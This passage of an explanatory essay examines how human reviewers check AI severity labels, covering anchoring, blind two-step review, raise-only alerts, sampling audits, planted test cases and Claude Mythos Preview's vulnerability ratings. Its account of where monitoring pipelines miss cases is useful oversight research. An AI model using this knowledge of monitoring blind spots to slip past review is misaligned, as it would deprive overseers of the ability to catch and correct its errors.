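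The benefit depends on the readers making independent mistakes. Suppose each reader recognises 80% of severe cases. If their errors are independent, both recognise 64% and exactly one recognises another 32%. A third reader of the same ability gets 80% of those disagreements right, which brings the total to about 90%. If the company instead escalated a case whenever either reader flagged it, the total would be 96%, with more false alarms. Letting the second reader see the first one's rating, or showing both the same label, would tend to lead them to make the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit.

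Each case takes at least two readings, and a disputed case takes three. A team that applied this to its whole queue would get through fewer than half as many cases. The design therefore suits small samples and decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to report a user to the police.

### Making the reviewer choose

Some designs show the model's suggestion but make it harder to accept without thought. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, that helps organisations test their own AI applications. A model rates each response and highlights the claims it relied on. The human reviewer sees that rating but has to select one from the full list of options rather than approve or reject the model's.

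This adds a few seconds and removes the imbalance in effort that probably affected the advertisement study, where accepting a finding was easier than adding one. It doesn't stop anchoring, since the model's rating is still on the screen. Tan and colleagues intended the design to reduce automation bias but did not test whether it worked, and reviewers in their pilot checked only about 40 outputs.

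The options should also start blank. In the veterinary trial, every answer defaulted to "no" and every probability to 0%, and about three-quarters of the probabilities stayed at 0%. Most findings really were absent, so many of those zeros probably reflected the radiologist's judgment, but nobody can distinguish them from the zeros left by radiologists who skipped the question.

### Alerts that can only raise a rating

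Wong and Wong propose a design that hides the model's output most of the time. The triage nurse rates the patient as usual while a model rates the same notes in the background. If the two agree, nothing appears. If the model rates the patient as more urgent than the nurse did, or if they disagree in another way that matters for safety, a senior nurse gets an alert with the model's reasons. The senior nurse may confirm the level or change it to a more urgent one, but not to a less urgent one.

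The design protects the first judgement from anchoring and directs people's attention to disputed cases. It also prevents the most dangerous effect of a wrong label, which is to reassure someone into dropping a justified concern. Nobody has tried it on live patients, but the study's results suggest roughly what it could do. Among 117 patients who turned out to need substantial treatment or admission, though not lifesaving care, the hospital's nurses had put 13 in the two least urgent categories and the model put 6 there. The reported test statistic implies that those 6 were all among the nurses' 13. Alerts could therefore have corrected the triage of 7 patients, if the senior nurse agreed each time, but not of the 6 whom both the nurses and the model underrated.

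A raise-only rule would increase overtriage. Of 96 patients with mild conditions, nurses had rated 18 too urgently and the model 19. Under the rule, the nurses' 18 errors would stand and the model could add between 1 and 19 more, depending on how many patients both had rated too urgently. A senior nurse might reject some of the alerts, but people could also learn to dismiss alerts if false ones were frequent.

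The absence of an alert can also mislead nurses who know that the model checks every rating, because they can infer that it probably agrees. In the mammogram study, experienced readers similarly missed more cancers when the software had marked nothing. The model should therefore check the rating only after the nurse has committed to a level, and nurses shouldn't rate less carefully because they expect it to catch their mistakes. The model also mustn't see the nurse's level before making its own assessment. If it tends to agree with what it is given, as Everett and colleagues' system did, it will fail to produce an alert when one is most needed.

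Fogliato and colleagues mention a related rule in child welfare. Hotline staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, but they need a supervisor's approval to close a report if the child is labeled as being at high risk of removal from home. A similar rule might have helped the Anthropic reviewers who dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments.

The rule only works if a case has some priority before the model rates it. Vulnerability reports from outsiders and concerns raised by staff do, so a company could let the model move them up the queue but never down. Stored transcripts mostly have no prior priority, and reviewers read them only if they are flagged. Anthropic could hardly have banned Claude from downgrading any of the 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan picked out, because people would then have had to read them all.

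### Separate cases and tasks

If problems arise because the AI and the radiologist share judgements, another response is to give them separate roles. The Radiological Society of North America's news article *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three arrangements proposed by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol. In the first, the AI prepares background from the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the image. In the second, the radiologist interprets the image first and the AI then drafts the report. In the third, the hospital divides the cases, with the AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others alone, and the two working together on the rest.

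Dividing tasks prevents anchoring only if the AI's part contains no hidden judgement. A background summary that mentions heart failure can frame a case, as the triage notes at Veterans Affairs hospitals may have done. Letting the AI draft the report after the radiologist has decided is less likely to cause anchoring, but someone must check that the draft matches the decision.

Dividing cases between the model and the radiologist removes the model's influence on the radiologist, because only one of them decides each case. In RSNA's example, a screening system clears normal results and passes only abnormal ones to a radiologist. A wrong "normal" can't anchor the radiologist's reading, because no radiologist sees the scan. In AI pre-triage, this arrangement is the filter itself. Rajpurkar and Topol propose their framework for hospitals to pilot, so it is not yet evidence that separation works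 better.

### When the model is the better judge

The main objection to hiding a label is that it throws away good advice. The AI was more accurate than the people in both trials. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial would presumably have stayed near 75% accuracy if they had never seen its suggestion. If a company's model is better than its reviewers at recognising danger, hiding the model's labels mostly leaves the reviewers' mistakes uncorrected.

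This applies less to two-step review, which delays the advice but doesn't withhold it. But the delay can have nearly the same effect, because reviewers may seldom revise their first judgment after seeing the advice. The veterinary radiologists had a revision rate of only 5%.

The data also support the objection when the model is usually right. On the clear-cut findings in the veterinary trial, showing the AI's output at the start raised accuracy by 2 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 4 where it was wrong. At those rates, showing it first improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where it was right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. By these rough thresholds, showing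 the label is better for a model that correctly rates 90% of severe cases.

That calculation assumes that the reviewer's judgement is final, but a company can hide the label from the reviewer and still use it. Suppose people read every case in a stream, and the model identifies 90% of the severe ones while a reviewer working blind identifies 70%. If their errors are independent, the reviewer catches 7 of every 10 severe cases that the model misses. A company that gives a second reading to every case that either one flags would therefore reread 97% of the severe cases. The reviewer helps because their mistakes differ from the model's, so a reviewer who always followed the label would add nothing, however accurate the label was.

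The model and the reviewer will probably share some blind spots. If the reviewer recognises only 3 in 10 of the cases that the model misses, the total falls to 93%. The second readings also take time and may be wrong. A team that has no time for them is likely to catch more severe cases by showing the label than by hiding it. The argument for blinding is strongest for unusual kinds of case that the model tends to miss, such as the chains of harmful actions that all three of Owiredu-Ashley's judges underrated.

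Showing only high labels would help reviewers find danger and might avoid the false reassurance that low labels can give, but reviewers would soon work out that a missing label means a low one. To prevent this, the company would also have to hide some high labels, chosen at random.

### Cases that never reach a screen

All these designs change only what happens after a case reaches a person. In the earlier example, reviewers escalated 684 of 1,000 severe cases. With a perfect display, they would escalate every severe case they read in time, which would raise the total to 855. The 100 cases that the filter removed would still be missed, like the January break-in that Anthropic's first search missed, because no reviewer would see them.

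Two-step review can cause reviewers to escalate fewer severe cases if it slows them down. Suppose it raises the escalation rate from 80% to 85% but reduces the share of forwarded cases that reviewers reach in time from 95% to 88%. They would then escalate about 673 of the 1,000 severe cases, 11 fewer than before. The veterinary trial found no such delay. In the doctors' trial, the AI-second group took about a minute longer per case, but that difference could be due to chance. A company would need to time its own reviewers to find out whether two-step review slows them down.

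## Checking what the labels leave out

A better display can't show reviewers a case that the filter removed, so a company has to look for such cases separately. The easiest check is to compare the model's labels with the decisions reviewers have already recorded. But high agreement means little if the reviewers saw the labels before deciding.

Suppose reviewers who have seen the model's label endorse 95% of correct labels and 80% of wrong ones. Their agreement multiplies the odds that a label is correct by only about 1.2 (0.95 ÷ 0.80). Reviewers who haven't seen the label might choose the same one 80% of the time when it is correct and 10% of the time when it is wrong. They would agree with the model less often, but their agreement would multiply the odds by 8 (0.80 ÷ 0.10).

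### Scoring a model against labels it suggested

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much this can make a model look better than it is. They hired 410 online workers to tag excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible tags, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by either GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

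The researchers scored the models with *F1*, which combines precision (the share of a model's flags that are correct) with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is 1 when a model finds every case without a false alarm, and close to 0 when either precision or sensitivity is close to 0. It doesn't count the cases that the model correctly left unflagged, so a model can't score well on a rare tag by never using it.

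GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against tags chosen by unaided people and 0.79 against tags chosen by people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's largest gain was on a tag for health education by community organisations, where F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's tags were identical in both comparisons, so its scores rose only because the human tags were different.

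Suppose, for example, that a model flags 100 cases as severe, 50 of them correctly, and misses another 50 severe cases. Its precision, sensitivity and F1 are all 0.5. Reviewers who see the labels then accept 30 of the 50 false alarms and agree that 30 of the 50 missed cases are harmless. If their decisions are treated as the correct answers, 80 of the 100 flags are right and the model missed only 20 severe cases, so its measured F1 is 0.8.

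The workers with suggestions don't seem to have been careless, since they took no less time and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others. The suggestions may also have improved some of the assisted tags by including themes that people had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues chose a subjective task with no independent right answer, so nobody can say how much of the rise is error. They also caution that experts might resist the suggestions more than online workers did.

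Agreement among reviewers rises for the same reason. Without help, only 8% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by all five reviewers. When the screen highlighted those tags in advance, the share was 38%. A company that shows each label to five reviewers and asks them to check it may mistake their agreement for five independent confirmations.

### Claude Mythos Preview's severity ratings

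Anthropic uses Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to search open-source software for security flaws and rate each one as critical, high, medium or low. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that expert contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of them, and a rating within one level in 98%.

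The 198 reports were not a random sample, since Anthropic sends the flaws it considers most severe to human reviewers. The contractors may also have seen Claude's ratings before giving their own. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Claude's rating goes on the report before any outside review, so the contractors could not have influenced Claude's rating, but it could have influenced theirs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, says that reviewers reproduce each flaw and then must "re-assess its severity", which suggests, but does not prove, that they knew the first rating. If they did, the 89% has the same weakness as GPT-4's 0.79.

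The May update also implies much lower agreement in a larger group of findings. By then, reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws and 1,094 to be of high or critical severity. Since an exact match requires the reviewer to choose "high" or "critical" too, reviewers matched the model's severity rating on at most 69% of the real flaws.

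A check from outside Anthropic produced an even lower figure. Echo, a software supply-chain security vendor, looked at 27 of the model's findings that had received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the model's ratings differed from independent scores and the maintainers' ratings for 14 of the 27. The model rated 13 too high, including seven of the eight it had called critical, and one too low, a flaw in a tool called jq.

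Echo seems to have checked every finding it could rather than drawing a sample. Garrity notes in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that about three weeks after its launch, the ledger still showed details of only 27 fixed flaws, all with CVEs. These are probably the same 27 that Echo checked. Maintainers had fixed and publicised these flaws first, and they may not resemble the rest. It is also unclear whether the maintainers knew the model's ratings when they chose their own, though if they did, they were quite willing to depart from them.

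Maintainers often have information that the model lacks. The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs automated business processes, as critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' work. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) describes how the team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours on five findings. They concluded that one was a low-severity security flaw, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of severity, since Anthropic hasn't published how Claude or the firms determine it, as Garrity points out.

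This suggests that the model tends to overtriage, but it is poor evidence that the model rarely undertriages. The model had rated four of the 27 findings medium and none low, so Echo's check could hardly have found a dangerous flaw rated low.

### The findings that nobody reviewed

The newest figures look better again. On 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) showed 88% exact agreement between Claude models and the outside firms across 1,868 findings.

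| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Most of the agreement is on "high" ratings. A firm that rated every report "high" would have matched Claude 60% of the time. The firms upheld only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings.

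The table also leaves out many findings because it covers only those on the ledger, which lists flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high flaws, so a flaw that Claude rates high and a firm lowers to medium is less likely to reach the ledger, and the disagreement is less likely to appear in the table. Of the flaws in the table that Claude had rated high or critical, the firms gave 96% one of those two ratings. In May the figure was 69% of real flaws. Newer models may rate more accurately, but this selection would produce a gap even if they didn't.

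Selection is a more serious problem for findings the model rated medium or low. As of May, the model had produced 23,019 candidate findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 28% of those 6,202. Outside firms had reviewed about 1,900 findings in all, so they had reviewed roughly 150 of the 16,817 rated medium or low, or less than 1%.

This matters more if the unreviewed pile contains many serious flaws. In the November table, Claude's apparent sensitivity was 97%, the share of flaws firms considered high or critical that it had also rated high or critical. The firms raised 38 of its 438 medium and low ratings (8.7%) to high or critical. If the same share of the 16,817 findings rated below high in May were underrated, they would include about 1,460 serious flaws. Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 among the findings rated high or critical, so the model's sensitivity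 would be about 73%. If only 1% were underrated, it would be 96%. We can't tell from the reviewed findings which is closer, because the 438 weren't a random sample either.

Reviewing the high ratings first is still sensible because it should turn up more serious flaws per hour of work, but it doesn't measure what the ratings miss. Defenders may also have to wait 15 days longer to learn about an underrated flaw. From January 2027, the target for publishing details under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will be 30 days for critical and high flaws and 45 days for others.

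### A blind sample from every severity level

An audit that measures misses has to include cases the model rated low. The company draws a random sample from every severity level and gives it to reviewers who can't see the labels. If the sample held only low-rated cases, the reviewers would know the labels anyway, and they would find so little that their attention would probably drift.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to check an AI judge that rated clinical decisions made by other AI systems. The judge scored every decision. Three people with clinical backgrounds independently scored each decision in a random sample, drawn separately from different groups of cases, without seeing the judge's labels. Senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. The judge and the clinicians differed most on how much harm a decision could do, the rating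 most like a severity label.

The company can sample some groups more heavily than others as long as it records each case's chance of selection. The estimated number of severe cases among those with low labels is then

estimated misses = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection), over every sampled low-rated case that turns out to be severe

A case that had a 1 in 200 chance of selection counts as 200 cases, to account for the 199 like it that nobody read. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. On average it gives the right answer, provided that every low-rated case had some chance of selection and the reviewers judge correctly. If some cases had no chance of selection, the estimate omits them without any sign that they are missing. For example, an audit of Anthropic's first search for break-ins would have missed the January incident if it had sampled only the transcripts that the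 search covered, because the incident was not among them.

Rarity makes a simple random sample very expensive. If a share *p* of low-rated cases are severe, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

In the earlier example of a million conversations, about 1 in 99,000 of the unflagged ones was severe. The audit would need about 297,000 of them. A reviewer who reads 50 a day would take 5,940 working days, or more than 25 years. (The formula assumes a stream much larger than the sample. For a single pile of 989,911 conversations with exactly ten misses, about 256,000 would do.)

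The sample would need to be larger in practice because reviewers make mistakes. If they missed 30% of severe cases, as the radiologists did when cancer was rare, it would have to grow to about 424,000 conversations. False alarms are the larger problem. A sample of 297,000 would contain three severe conversations on average, but if reviewers mislabeled 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as severe, they would also report about 297 false cases, inflating the estimate. A specialist therefore needs to confirm every reported case without seeing the model's label.

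### Looking harder where misses are likely

No company will read 297,000 harmless conversations to find three severe ones. It can search far more efficiently by looking where misses are likely. These include cases that scored just below the cut-off, kinds of case that the model has underrated before, such as chains of harmful actions, and cases whose rating changes when the model rates them again. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, a security company's account of its own testing, reports that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs.

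Suppose 6 of the 10 missed conversations are among the 10,000 that scored just below the cut-off, and the company can afford to read 10,000 in total. It splits the reading evenly:

| Unflagged conversations | Number | Severe | Read | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 10,000 | 6 | 5,000 | 2 |
| All others | 979,911 | 4 | 5,000 | about 196 |

The audit now has a 98% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with about 10% for a simple random sample of the same size. It would typically find three misses near the cut-off and estimate that there are six there, which is the correct number.

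The audit would usually find none of the other four. About once in 50 such audits, it would find one, and the estimate would jump by 196. These rare jumps make the estimator right on average, but any single estimate is likely to be too low or much too high. A company should therefore report the two groups separately. If an audit found no severe conversations in a sample of 5,000 from the other group, it would show only, with 95% confidence, that at most about 590 remain in that group.

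The second group is worth keeping, even though the finds are near the cut-off. If the company spent its whole budget there, it would check only the mistakes it already expects, and the audit would miss any kind of attack that the model ranks far below the cut-off.

### Planting cases with known answers

Because severe cases are rare, a company can also create some and add them to the real transcripts before the model's first pass. If it adds 100 and reviewers escalate 68 of them, the escalation rate for cases like these is probably between 58% and 76%. To learn that from naturally occurring cases, the company would first have to find 100 of them, including the ones its own system had missed.

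A planted case tests different things depending on where it enters the stream. If it goes directly into the reviewers' queue with a low label, it tests only the reviewer. If it enters before the first pass, it tests the filter, the delay and the reviewer together, and the company can use its records to trace where each lost case went.

A company can't use planted cases to estimate how many real severe cases exist or how many the system misses, because it chose how many cases to plant. Planted cases also cover only the kinds of danger somebody thought of. If the filter catches 95 of 100 planted conversations about building weapons, that is little evidence that it would catch an attacker who spreads requests across several accounts to hide their purpose. A low score on planted cases is therefore more informative than a high one, as long as the cases are realistic.

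Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. An invented transcript may be tidier than a real one, come from an account with no history, or repeat a plot that a colleague has mentioned. Reviewers who recognise tests will escalate them more reliably than real cases, so the measured rate will be too high. Planting cases also makes severe cases more common. The queue in the earlier example had 90 severe conversations among 10,089. Adding 90 more would nearly double their share, which could lead reviewers to miss fewer of them. The company can limit this effect by adding the planted cases slowly, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did with their mammograms.

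Planted cases should be harder to spot if they are real past cases with altered details than if they are invented. After reviewers decide a case, the company can also ask them whether they think it was a test. If they suspect planted cases much more often than real severe ones, the company should give the results less weight. Someone who knows which cases are planted also has to intercept any escalations of them before anyone calls the police.

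### Withholding labels at random

The company can measure how the label affects reviewers' decisions, which neither a blind sample nor planted cases can show alone, by hiding it on a random share of the cases in the queue and comparing escalation rates. Apart from chance, the two groups differ only in whether the label is shown. This avoids the problem in comparing nurses who agreed with the AI tool to those who didn't, since the ones who agreed may simply have been better nurses. The hidden labels must include high ones, or reviewers will read a blank as a low rating. The cases should also keep their places in the queue so that the comparison measures the effect of framing rather than delay.

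The company will quickly learn how labels affect harmless cases, because it has thousands of them. Severe cases with low labels matter most, but there are very few. The experiment needs roughly 100 such cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in escalation from 60% without the label to 40% with it. The practical way to get that many is to plant 200 severe cases that the model has actually underrated, and show the low label on a random half. Comparing each reviewer's first and final judgement in a two-step review would be easier, but reviewers who know that a label is coming may read cases differently from those who never get one.

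Hiding a correct high label could lead the reviewer to close a severe case. A second reviewer should therefore read any case that had a hidden high label and that the first reviewer did not escalate. This happens after the first decision is recorded, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

### Tracing outcomes back to the first label

The company learns of some severe cases from victims, journalists or the police rather than from an audit. For each one, it can look up the first label and every later decision, which would show whether the filter dropped the case, the case waited too long, or a reviewer read it and closed it. These cases can't give a miss rate, because they are a biased sample that overrepresents harms someone notices. But they can include kinds of danger that nobody thought to plant, and the company can add each new kind to the planted cases and to the list of places to look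 harder.

Tracing works only if the company keeps the original label. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal*, the public record of the Temporal flaw, still shows Claude's critical rating, although the dashboard now lists the flaw as low. Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding's details, including Claude's rating, often before anyone outside the company can see them. If Anthropic later changed the rating, the fingerprint would no longer match. When an outside firm revises its assessment, the record shows the old and new ratings side by side.

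The same record shows that a label can be passed along before anyone checks it. The record includes no rating from an outside firm. According to the record, the flaw was found by reading the code, and nobody had yet reproduced it on a running system when the report went to the maintainers.
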